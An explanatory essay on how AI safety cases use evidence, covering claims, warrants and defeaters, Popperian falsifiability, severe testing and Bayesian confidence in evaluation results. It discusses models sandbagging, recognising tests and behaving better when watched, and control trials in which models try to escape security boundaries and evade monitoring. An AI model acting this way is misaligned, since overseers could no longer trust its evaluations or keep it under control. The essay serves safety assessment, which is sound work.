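# Falsifiability and evidence in AI safety cases

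## What is an AI safety case, and where do tests enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, AI researchers and companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. The developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent reviewer then checks it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make the decision.

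Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases in the United Kingdom to the nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the rise of safety cases to criticism of fixed design rules after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator may now have to approve a safety case before it licenses a facility. Most practitioners think the method works, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics hold that safety cases give a false sense of assurance.

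A safety case has four parts on their account. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence consists of observable facts: test results, but also expert judgements, mathematical models, proofs and records of a company's procedures. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including the model, its safeguards, who has access, for how long, and which changes would call for a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they have good reason not to. The conclusion must be about outcomes, so a developer who shows only that it ran the best tests available has not yet made a safety case.

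AI companies are still some way from this. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines in that post covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and left out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Outsiders can check little of this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that frontier developers do not currently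 offer customers safety cases for their models, which those customers could build into cases for their own products. (Google DeepMind's published case on scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of aims of its own, comes closest.)

### Claims, warrants, evidence and defeaters

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. A rule then explains why the evidence supports the claim. They call this rule the "argument", but "warrant" is clearer because "argument" also means the safety case's whole chain of reasoning. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, invalidates a step in that reasoning or makes the conclusion false.

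Here is an invented case, in which the evidence comes from an evaluation, a designed test of what an AI system can do or tends to do:

```
CLAIM      The model cannot break into a company network
           on its own.
              ^
WARRANT    A model that could do so would have solved
           some of these exercises.     <--- DEFEATER
              ^                         The model had poor
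EVIDENCE   The model solved none        tools, so even a
           of 40 exercises.             capable one would

have failed.
```

Because of this defeater, the claim may be false even though all 40 failures happened and the log is accurate. Defeaters of this kind are common enough to serve as the examples in *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording defeaters systematically: an unsupported inference step, a known limit of the evaluation method, and a mismatch between what the evidence covers and what the claim covers.

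A developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or drop the warrant. Barrett and colleagues dropped an inherited warrant while developing the code-oversight part of a trial case about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Some doubt always remains. For safety-critical systems, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) requires that someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk behind each remaining defeater.

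AI safety cases depend more on tests than those in older industries do. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, analyse how its parts can fail, and expect the same input to give the same output. Developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. For this reason, Lee and colleagues think the traditional logic is insufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have responded. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft stayed in the air, whereas AI safety cases rely on the developer's failure to find a problem at the end. The criticism is fair up to a point, since developers could include more evidence from training, for instance on steps taken to keep knowledge of dangerous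 weapons out of a model. But no one can yet predict a model's abilities from its design, so testing is still necessary.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds, and illustrates each with a reason to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service might say that the diamond is secure (deference).

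In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Testing this directly would be unsafe because it would mean letting the system try to build a weapon. Instead, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways of causing the harm and designs proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. For example, to test whether a system could survive and copy itself on the internet while earning money, testers might ask it to set up an account on an online labour marketplace. The red team chooses the tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan.

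Testers can currently measure whether the model completes the proxy tasks, including after fine-tuning (further training on worked examples of those tasks). Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument as already practical and potentially strong, provided that the model falls well short of the dangerous capability. They also expected the argument to fail eventually, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the capabilities in question, making the claim of inability false.

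Control arguments take over at that point. The developer grants that the system might be dangerous if left alone and claims that monitoring, isolation or other measures will stop it. Testers can attack those measures now. OpenAI reports that it sets teams of its strongest models to reach the live internet from inside its training environment, escape its security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be cut off. Such trials can even yield a number. Suppose the developer shuts everything down the first time it catches an attempt. If attempts are independent of one another, Clymer and colleagues put the chance that one succeeds before any is caught at

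P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

To use invented figures, a system that succeeds in 1% of trials and is caught in 30% would have a probability of 0.01/0.31, or about 3%, of succeeding before it is caught. This assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful because a system that tries, fails and escapes notice may learn something about the controls. One suggested remedy is to allow the system some practice attempts before the measurement starts. The estimate also covers only the strategies that the testers included in the trials.

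Trustworthiness, the claim that a system would not cause the harm even if it could, is harder to test. Testers can check a system's conduct only in situations where people can reliably judge it, and deployment brings other situations. A brake cable that snaps very rarely may pass every test and still fail once the manufacturer has sold enough cars, and a model may likewise fail on rare inputs that testing misses. A model might also behave well only as long as it detects no good opportunity to misbehave, and its test results would then look the same as those of a trustworthy model. Clymer and colleagues thought that strong trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would need fundamental research. Two years later, OpenAI still writes that it cannot fully rely on alignment (a model's disposition to act as intended) to prevent harm, and that it therefore depends heavily on security and isolation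 during research.

Deference means accepting AI advisors' word that another system is safe. Testers can check how competent and well calibrated the advisors are on questions whose answers people know. But the advisors would be most useful on questions people cannot answer, such as whether thousands of pages of technical research show that a new system is safe. For those questions, a developer needs a trustworthiness argument about the advisors.

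Inability arguments have the most developed tests, and Buhl and colleagues expected the first AI safety cases to rely on them. They also provide the simplest example of how much we can conclude from a test result.

### From a failed task to a safe deployment

Take the invented model again, the one that failed all 40 intrusion exercises. Its developer wants to sell access to it as a coding assistant and to go on improving it. The safety case then has to climb through four claims:

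1. The model failed these tasks.
2. The model lacks the capability to break into a company network on its own.
3. The deployed system cannot cause a damaging break-in.
4. The same holds for the model's successors until the next round of tests.

The tests directly address only the first claim in the list. A reviewer can read the logs, look for scoring errors and rerun some of the exercises.

To conclude from a model's failures that it lacks a capability, the developer must justify two assumptions. The first is that a model able to break into a network could do at least some of these exercises, and the second is that the testers elicited the model's best performance. One success proves a capability, but a failure can also result from a poor prompt or from the model holding back. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations is meant to rule out these other explanations, but Clymer and colleagues list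 several ways it can miss a capability. The model may be able to solve the task by a method that the demonstrations do not contain. The optimisation may fail, or the examples may be too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. They add that the assumptions behind the technique were poorly understood when they wrote.

Even if the model lacks the capability, a damaging break-in may not require it. A criminal with some skill could use the model only for the parts they find difficult, or wrap it in scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work in steps. Many copies working together might manage what one cannot. The warrant here is that the red team has thought of the routes that matter, or at least has kept up with the people who will look for them. The 40 exercises provide no evidence about a route that nobody considered. Ordinary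 use also differs from testing in more mundane ways. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, where a conversation develops over many turns. The developer making the safety case might reply that it monitors customers and would stop an intrusion. That could be a good reply, but it replaces the inability argument with a control argument, which would need evidence from tests of the monitoring.

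There are no test results for successors, since the models do not exist yet. A forecast combined with a margin of safety could justify the claim about them. The 40 exercises help little in establishing the margin if they are all equally hard, because a model that nearly solved them and a model that never came close both score zero. Easier versions of the tasks would separate the two. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with an explicit buffer, which allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding and for a set amount of extra training. Once the developer has used up that amount, it needs a new case. A more cautious developer could limit the scope to the exact model it tested and drop the claim about successors. That is the honest choice when no forecast is available, but the case then expires with the next significant update. A business that builds on another company's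 model may not know when that happens, since such models can change without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

Most of the doubt in such a chain can come from the steps after the tests. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer can give each claim a probability, assuming the claims it depends on are true, and multiply these to get the probability that every claim holds. If a reviewer is 99% sure of the test record and 90% sure of each of the three later steps, all four claims hold with a probability of about 72%. A perfect test record would raise that only to 73%. The remaining 27% is the probability that the reasoning fails somewhere, not the probability of a break-in. If the reasoning fails, a break-in may still be unlikely, but the safety case no longer gives a reason to think so.

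More runs of the same exercises would therefore barely help this developer. Nearly all the doubt is about the warrants, which are that the tasks were the right ones, the model did its best, the red team missed no important route, and next year's model will resemble this year's. A safety claim that rests on them is worth more if it is falsifiable, meaning that some observation people can obtain would count against it. What can support the steps beyond the test results, and what could refute them?

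## What makes a safety claim falsifiable?

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as a way to separate empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* compares two forecasts. "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would refute it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not empirical because no weather could refute it. Popper thought unfalsifiable statements could still be meaningful, even though experience cannot test them. He also thought that a statement tells us more about the world when it rules out more.

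Popper's criterion rests on an asymmetry. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. "The model cannot do T", where T is some dangerous task, works the same way because it covers every attempt, with every prompt and every tool. One success refutes it, but no number of failures proves it. "The model can do T" is the reverse, since one success proves it but no number of failures refutes it. Similarly, failing to find a unicorn in one place does not rule out that there is one elsewhere (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

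Any test could refute a developer's claim that a model cannot do a task T, but no test could refute a critic's bare claim that it can. The critic can make the claim falsifiable by adding limits, for example "a skilled user could get the model to do T within a week, using ordinary security tools". If several skilled users tried for a week and failed, that would count against the claim.

### Claims about probabilities

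Developers often claim that a failure is rare, not that it never happens. No result strictly contradicts such a claim. If a developer says that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in at most 1% of attempts, ten successes in ten attempts would be extremely unlikely but still possible. Popper's answer, which the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo describes in her chapter *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), was to treat a probability estimate as falsified once people could reproduce a deviation from it. Logic does not require this, so scientists have to adopt it as a rule.

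For the 1% claim, the rule might be to run 200 independent attempts and reject the claim if six or more succeed. The developer would then reject the claim about 1.6% of the time if the true success rate is exactly 1%, and about 94% of the time if it is 5%. The rule has to name a range of results, such as "six or more", because any result is improbable when described in enough detail. For example, the exact wording of the 200 transcripts had a tiny chance of occurring whatever the success rate was.

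The developer also has to fix the rule before seeing the results. A model with a 5% success rate would pass this test only about 6% of the time, but a developer who repeated the whole test ten times would have a 47% chance of at least one pass to report. Mayo cites the committee that investigated the psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had published fictitious data. The committee condemned researchers who repeat an experiment until it works, because this makes their hypotheses immune to the facts. Raising the threshold after counting the successes makes a safety claim immune in the same way.

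### What a failed prediction refutes

Pierre Duhem, a physicist writing in the early twentieth century, argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that even when a result clearly contradicts a prediction, the experiment can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. One of his examples is O. Wiener's attempt to refute F. E. Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a certain pattern of light and dark bands should appear, and it did not. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, and Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using average potential energy instead. The experiment showed that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, although Gillies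 stresses that Duhem and W. V. Quine held different theses.

Auxiliary assumptions are the extra premises needed to derive a prediction. For the invented model and its 40 intrusion exercises, they are that the testers brought out its best performance (full elicitation), that it did not underperform on purpose (no sandbagging), and that a model capable of a real break-in could solve some of the exercises (representative tasks). When the model solves none, we can conclude only that it lacks the ability or that at least one of these assumptions is false. The developer concludes that it lacks the ability, but a critic can insist that it has the ability and blame the prompts. If the model had solved an exercise, the developer might still have denied that it had the ability, arguing that the exercise was easier than a real break-in or that its solution had leaked into the training data.

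Evaluators have to consider whether a model that may recognise a test is sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Physicists do not have this problem because, as King (2026) remarks in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, nature is honest, in the sense that the physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter. Wiener, for example, might have misunderstood light, but he did not have to consider whether his results reflected deliberate deception.

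Popper admitted that people can always evade refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition or refusing to accept the result. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, contends that Duhem's argument does not imply that every hypothesis can be saved by adjusting other assumptions. But the assumptions in AI safety cases are so loose that a developer can usually find an adjustment that saves the claim.

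Some of these adjustments are reasonable. Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* gives the example of Dayton Miller, who in 1925 tried to repeat the experiment showing that the speed of light is constant. He reported a conflicting result, and physicists kept the theory of relativity anyway. Popper's follower Imre Lakatos proposed judging an adjustment by whether it yields a new prediction that people can check. If the prediction comes true, we have learned something. If the adjustment only explains away the awkward result, the theory is in decline.

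Suppose the model solves one of the 40 exercises and the developer blames a leaked solution. If the developer is right, the model should fail a newly written exercise of the same difficulty, which the testers can check. If the model solves that one too, the leak doesn't explain its success. If the developer says only that the exercise "did not really test intrusion", without describing one that would, the testers have nothing to check. The same standard applies to a critic who says the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If the critic is right, a little fine-tuning might improve performance by more than the model could have learned from the training examples. But if the critic adds that the model sandbags too well for any method to reveal it, no result could count against the accusation.

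Investigators can also test an auxiliary assumption on its own. Mayo's example is kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes, but the agent behind kuru seemed to be pure protein. To check whether they had simply missed the nucleic acid, researchers used techniques known to kill viruses and bacteria, such as ultraviolet light and boiling. The agent survived, but substances known to destroy proteins deactivated it. Evaluators could similarly check their elicitation by training a model to have a skill and hide it, then seeing whether their usual methods bring the skill out. If those methods fail, 40 failures by another model tested in the same way are much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill.

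### Severe tests

A developer can make a falsifiable claim and then choose a test that would almost never falsify it. Mayo's (2024) severity requirement does not count such a test as good evidence. Under this requirement, we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one, and the severity of the test is that probability. Mayo (2019) concludes in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people kept it after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it. The 40 intrusion exercises were not a severe test if the model had poor tools.

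A test's severity depends on which flaw we have in mind. The test with 200 attempts would catch a success rate of 5% about 94% of the time, but a rate of 2% only about 21% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 5% but poor evidence that it is below 2%, even though the 1% claim would be false at either rate. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* raises a related objection. Statisticians usually calculate how probable a result is if a hypothesis is true, and Mayo is slow to explain how to calculate it if the hypothesis is merely false. Testers can work through the alternatives one at a time when the claim is about a success rate. They cannot do this for a claim such as "this model is not scheming", because nobody has a collection of known schemers from which to learn how often a schemer would pass. A developer should therefore name the flaw that a test would probably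 have caught, rather than just call the test severe.

Severity also fills a gap in Popper's account. He denied that passing tests makes a theory true or even probable, and Mayo points out that on his view a good test record shows past success but gives little reason to expect future reliability. A safety case is about the future, and a severe test gives the developer a reason to expect the result to hold if deployment resembles the test, though the resemblance needs its own evidence.

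Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the idea of severity into a statistical procedure. It covers one part of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that its designers say it measures. Coston's question is whether an algorithm that should predict one thing actually predicts another, such as a law school admissions algorithm that predicts an applicant's race better than their success. The procedure starts by presuming this flaw, and the algorithm passes only if the data reject the presumption. With several measures of success, it works like this:

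1. The analyst chooses permissible outcomes (first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam) and an impermissible one (race or gender).
2. The analyst converts the algorithm's score into a separate calibrated probability for each outcome, using data held back for this purpose.
3. For each applicant, the analyst ranks the outcomes by how far the probability was from what happened.
4. The analyst shuffles the outcomes within each applicant many times to see what average rank the impermissible outcome would get by chance. The algorithm passes if its predictions of that outcome are worse than chance would explain.

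Anything short of a pass is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied this to data from the Law School Admission Council, using three models that predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. One was an ordinary statistical model, and the other two had extra training, one to hide race and the other to hide gender. The ordinary model and the one trained to hide gender both passed the test for gender, but neither the ordinary model nor the one trained to hide race passed the test for race. The ordinary model predicted race better than any other outcome for 91% of applicants.

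That 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the people in the data are white. After calibration, a score containing no information would give every applicant a 93% chance of being white, which is close to the truth for most of them, but only about a 50% chance of above-median grades. Such a score could fail even though it revealed nothing about race. Coston's other results better support the case against the ordinary model. Given one white and one non-white applicant picked at random, the model gives the white applicant the higher score about 89% of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it gives the better student the higher score only about 63% of the time. The case against the model trained to hide race is weaker, because its correlation with race was only about 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model.

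Coston also tested whether COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, predicted re-arrest better than race did. Because Coston made two comparisons, the rule required a p-value of 0.025 or less, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the flaw is present. The p-value was 0.0255, so COMPAS did not pass. An analyst who had not fixed the rule in advance could easily have convinced themselves that it did.

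The procedure works only for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, but evaluations of AI models raise the same question. For example, a test of whether a model is willing to sabotage code might instead measure how well it codes, since a model without the skill to carry out sabotage would get the same result as one that refused to try.

### Before deployment, during it, or too late

Popper's criterion does not tell us what it would cost to obtain the refuting observation. In a safety case this matters a great deal.

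| When people could refute the claim | Example of a claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The model breaks into a practice network in at most 1% of attempts. | Six or more successes in 200 attempts |
| During deployment, by monitoring at a tolerable cost | The model tries to switch off logging in at most one in 10,000 coding sessions. | More attempts in an audit than a threshold set in advance |
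| Only when the harm occurs | The model will not help anyone cause an event that kills 1,000 people. | Such an event |

Monitoring is an acceptable way to test a safety claim only if each violation is small, visible and reversible. For example, an attempt to switch off logging does little damage if a separate system records the attempt and engineers can switch the logging back on. If the model could also evade that system, the developer might learn of the attempt only from its consequences.

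Claims about catastrophes are the hardest to refute in time. Buhl and colleagues' example target is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the true probability were one in a thousand a year, 10,000 times too high, the chance of a decade without such an event would still be about 99%. A decade without one is therefore almost no evidence that the developer has met the target, and if an event did happen, we would learn of the failure too late. Popper would count the claim as empirical, but a board deciding whether to release a model cannot wait for the observation that would refute it. The developer has to support the claim with narrower ones that tests or monitoring could refute, and a reviewer can then challenge the warrants that connect these to the claim about catastrophe.

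### Rewriting a vague claim

The hypothetical claim "The model poses low risk of sabotage" is hard to falsify. After an incident, the developer could say that the risk was low but happened to materialise, or that the model made a mistake rather than committing sabotage. Five changes to the claim would rule out these replies.

1. **Define the act.** "Sabotage" becomes a list of actions that reviewers can recognise without knowing the model's motives: inserting a security flaw, falsifying a test result or switching off monitoring, when nobody asked for it.
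2. **Name the system and setting.** The claim now covers one version of the model, working as a coding agent with a stated set of tools and permissions.
3. **Replace "low" with a number and a decision rule.** The model takes a listed action in at most 1% of tasks that give it an opportunity. The developer will reject the claim if reviewers find six or more cases in 200 test tasks.
4. **Check the auxiliary assumptions.** Before the test, the developer plants examples of sabotage and confirms that reviewers find at least 90% of them. It also checks whether the model can tell the test tasks from real work. If either check fails, the test is void and does not count as a pass.
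5. **Say what would refute the claim after release.** Reviewers audit 200 real tasks of the same kind every month, using the same rule, and the claim expires when the developer changes the model.

The claim now reads:

> This version of the model, working as a coding agent with the listed permissions, takes one of the listed actions without instruction in at most 1% of tasks where it has the opportunity. We will withdraw this claim if reviewers confirm six or more such cases in the 200 test tasks or in any monthly audit of 200 real tasks.

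Even if the true rate is exactly 1%, twelve monthly audits have about an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The developer might accept this or choose a higher threshold, which would catch fewer real problems. The new claim also doesn't cover forms of sabotage missing from the list. And a rate of 1% might be far too high if a single act could do serious damage, so the developer still needs to argue that this rate means low risk.

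### Evidence in degrees

Bayesians, who assign probabilities to beliefs and update them on new evidence, would object that refutation is too all-or-nothing, because a bad result usually makes a claim less probable without ruling it out. They deal with Duhem's problem by assigning a probability to the claim and to each auxiliary assumption, then seeing which of these probabilities the result lowers.

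Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model cannot do T and thinks there is a 5% chance that the solution to a test task has leaked. The model will certainly succeed if the solution has leaked. Otherwise it will succeed 80% of the time if it can do T and never if it cannot. After one success, the developer should be only about 36% sure that the model cannot do T. But if the developer had put the chance of a leak at 30%, the same success would leave them about 76% sure. Mayo objects to this approach because people can adjust such numbers until the blame falls where they want it.

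The decision rule for the 1% claim is open to the same objection. Suppose developers make this claim about 1,000 models, of which one has a success rate of 5% and the others have exactly 1%. If one of these models fails the test, the claim about it is still about 94% likely to be true. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) makes a similar point about science, where even careful researchers will publish mostly false positives if few of the hypotheses they test are true. A failed safety test may therefore be enough to justify a pause and a second test without being enough to conclude that the claim is false.

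The Bayesian objection is right about how much a single result can prove, but safety claims still need to be falsifiable. If passing a test makes a claim more probable, failing it must make the claim less probable, because the probability before the test is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. A developer who would explain away every failure therefore cannot count the passes as support. Bayesians can also add a decision rule, such as withdrawing the claim when its probability falls below some level. Mayo accepts this as a way for them to falsify claims, provided they can show that the rule is not often mistaken.

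The two sides disagree about whether it matters how a tester decides when to stop. Mayo (2025) criticises tests based on the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses, because the factor stays the same whether the tester planned the number of attempts or stopped when the results looked good. Many Bayesians see nothing wrong with that if the tester reports every attempt. Neither side would accept a developer running the test ten times and reporting only the pass. So a developer should publish its decision rule and its estimate of how likely a leak is before testing begins, and report every run afterwards.

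## How much does a passed test support a safety claim?

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much a passed test supports a safety claim. In its odds form, the rule is

odds of the claim after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of 19 to 1 are the same as a probability of 95%.

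Take the claim that a model has no serious hidden problem, such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of work. A clean result means that the tests found no such problem. Its likelihood ratio depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the tests flag a sound model, and on the detection probability, which is the chance that they reveal a problem that is really there (the severity of the test, in Mayo's terms, for that flaw):

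likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − detection probability).

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 5% chance its model has a serious hidden problem, and suppose its tests flag 5% of sound models. Of 10,000 such models, 500 would have the problem and 9,500 would not. The tests would pass 9,025 of the sound models. If the tests catch 90% of faulty models, they would also pass 50 faulty ones, so 50 of the 9,075 models that pass, or about 0.6%, would have the problem.

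| Detection probability | Faulty models that pass | All models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9,075 | 9.5 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 350 | 9,375 | 1.4 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 475 | 9,500 | 1 | 5% |

With a detection probability of 5%, the tests flag faulty models no more often than sound ones, so a pass is no evidence of safety, however much work went into the tests. At 30%, the tests are worth running, but mainly because a flag would be informative. It would raise the probability of a problem from 5% to 24%, while a pass would lower it only to 3.7%.

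A developer who reports only the final probability hides how much of it came from the tests. If the developer had started at 1% instead of 5%, the tests with a detection probability of 30% would have left a 0.7% chance of a problem. That is nearly as low as the 0.6% in the table, but most of the reassurance would have come from the starting estimate. Confirmation measures address this by scoring how much the evidence changes a belief rather than how strong the belief ends up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter method for building safety cases, recommends them for judging the strength of evidence.

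One such measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 10, the three rows of the table score 0.98, 0.13 and 0. Because the measure is a logarithm, the scores of independent tests can be added. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure divides the difference between the same two probabilities by their sum, so every score falls between −1 and 1. The three rows score 0.81, 0.15 and 0 on this measure.

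*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies Good's measure to the step from a measured claim, which states what the testers measured, to a useful claim, which states what the safety case needs. In the paper's example, the measured claim is about how much of a program the tests exercised, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. For an AI model, the measured claim might be that auditors found no hidden goal, and the useful claim that the model has none.

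### Whose probabilities?

An obvious objection is that nobody has an objective way to supply the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confidence in a safety case is a subjective judgement, which experts should preferably reach by consensus. For this reason, *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) avoids putting numbers on confidence and instead looks for arguments that no new information would overturn. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that even the method's inventors attach little significance to the absolute values calculated for an argument's top-level claim, and use them mainly to compare versions of the argument or to decide where more work would help. Practitioners seem unenthusiastic too. The same paper describes interviews with 19 of them, only one of whom had anything good to say about quantitative methods.

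People can interpret verbal estimates of likelihood differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. To show that numerical estimates also have problems, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

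Another option is to count defeaters, or doubts about the case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine of the ten doubts raised. This avoids guessing a probability, but the notation does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A case that resolves nine trivial doubts but not whether the model was sandbagging also scores 9|10.

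Reasonable people may differ by a factor of ten on the starting probability, as the objection says, but they can check whether their disagreement matters, which weakens the objection. Suppose a board wants the chance of a hidden problem to be below 1% after a clean result, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. A member who starts at 2% needs a detection probability of at least 53%, one who starts at 5% needs 82%, and one who starts at 10% needs 91%. All of them can agree that a test with a detection probability of 30% is not good enough. The false-alarm rate hardly affects how strong the evidence from a clean result is. If it rose from 5% to 20%, the likelihood ratio at 90% detection would fall only from 9.5 to 8. So the board should spend most of its time on the detection probability, which people can at least partly measure.

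### Why counting tests misleads

Developers often support a claim with many tests. If ten tests each catch half of all problems and miss them independently, the chance that all ten miss a given problem is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so passing all ten would be excellent evidence for the claim.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that one shared flaw makes all ten tests miss the problem, and that otherwise they work as before. The chance that they all miss it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 30%. With only five tests it would have been 32%, so the other five lowered it by about two percentage points, and another hundred would lower it by almost nothing. A single new test that the flaw does not affect, and that also catches half of all problems, would cut the 30% to 15%.

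If we ignore false alarms, each clean result from independent tests doubles the odds that the model is sound. With the possible shared flaw, the first clean result multiplies the odds by about 1.5, but the tenth multiplies them by only 1.002. By then, a faulty model that has passed nine tests is almost certain to pass the next, because the likeliest explanation for its passing is that the tests can't detect its fault. From the statement "the model passed all ten tests", a reader can't tell whether the tests are independent or might share a flaw.

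Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the combined confidence from two lines of evidence depends on their overlap. If each gives 49% confidence in a claim, together they give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they rule out exactly the same worries, and 98% if they rule out entirely different ones. This is why their current method, unlike their earlier one, does not simply multiply confidences up the whole argument. Each step adds doubt when a claim needs every step to hold, as in the four-step chain from a failed exercise to a safe deployment, but each independent line of evidence for the same claim reduces doubt.

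Their treatment of doubtful independence is harder to accept. In one example they have 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If the methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are diverse and independent, which gives 89.5%. But testing alone already gave 95%, and a second method that agrees with it should at worst add nothing. Their formula for complete overlap gives a lower limit of 95%. A developer who is unsure about independence should therefore report the range, here 95% to 99.5%.

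### Why tests miss problems

In AI evaluations, the most worrying shared flaw is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines the tests if a faulty model behaves better when it recognises one. A sound model would pass whether or not it recognised the test, so awareness makes a clean result more likely only for faulty models. Suppose tests would catch 90% of faulty models that mistook them for real work, but half of the faulty models recognise the tests and behave well. The probability of detection then falls to 45%. In the constructed example, a clean result would leave a 3% chance of a problem, five times the 0.6% the developer thought it had reached.

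Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading a model's internal states found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this in its reasoning. How much detection probability the tests lost depends on whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour and on which scenarios prompted it, so the loss need not be 29%. If the suspicion did not change behaviour, the tests lost nothing. If it changed behaviour but occurred at random, the other 71% of transcripts could still have exposed a common problem. The loss would be much larger if the model suspected a test in exactly those scenarios that the testers had built to tempt it.

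Keeping only the transcripts in which the model does not mention a test does not show that the model was unaware of being tested. Researchers at Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of their audits this way and warned that it is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. They added that a simulated deployment is never a perfect copy of a real one.

When a safety case claims that a model lacks a skill, a poor test score is the reassuring result, and the detection probability is the chance that the testers would have brought out the skill if the model had it. Sandbagging and weak elicitation lower this probability.

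Some tests are too easy to pass. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of model behaviour, models scored close to the maximum on the scenarios for sandbagging and harmful content. The paper suggests that either current models handle these situations well or the scenarios need refinement. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is right. To find out, someone would have to run the scenarios on a model known to sandbag and see whether it scores lower.

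### Planting problems to measure detection

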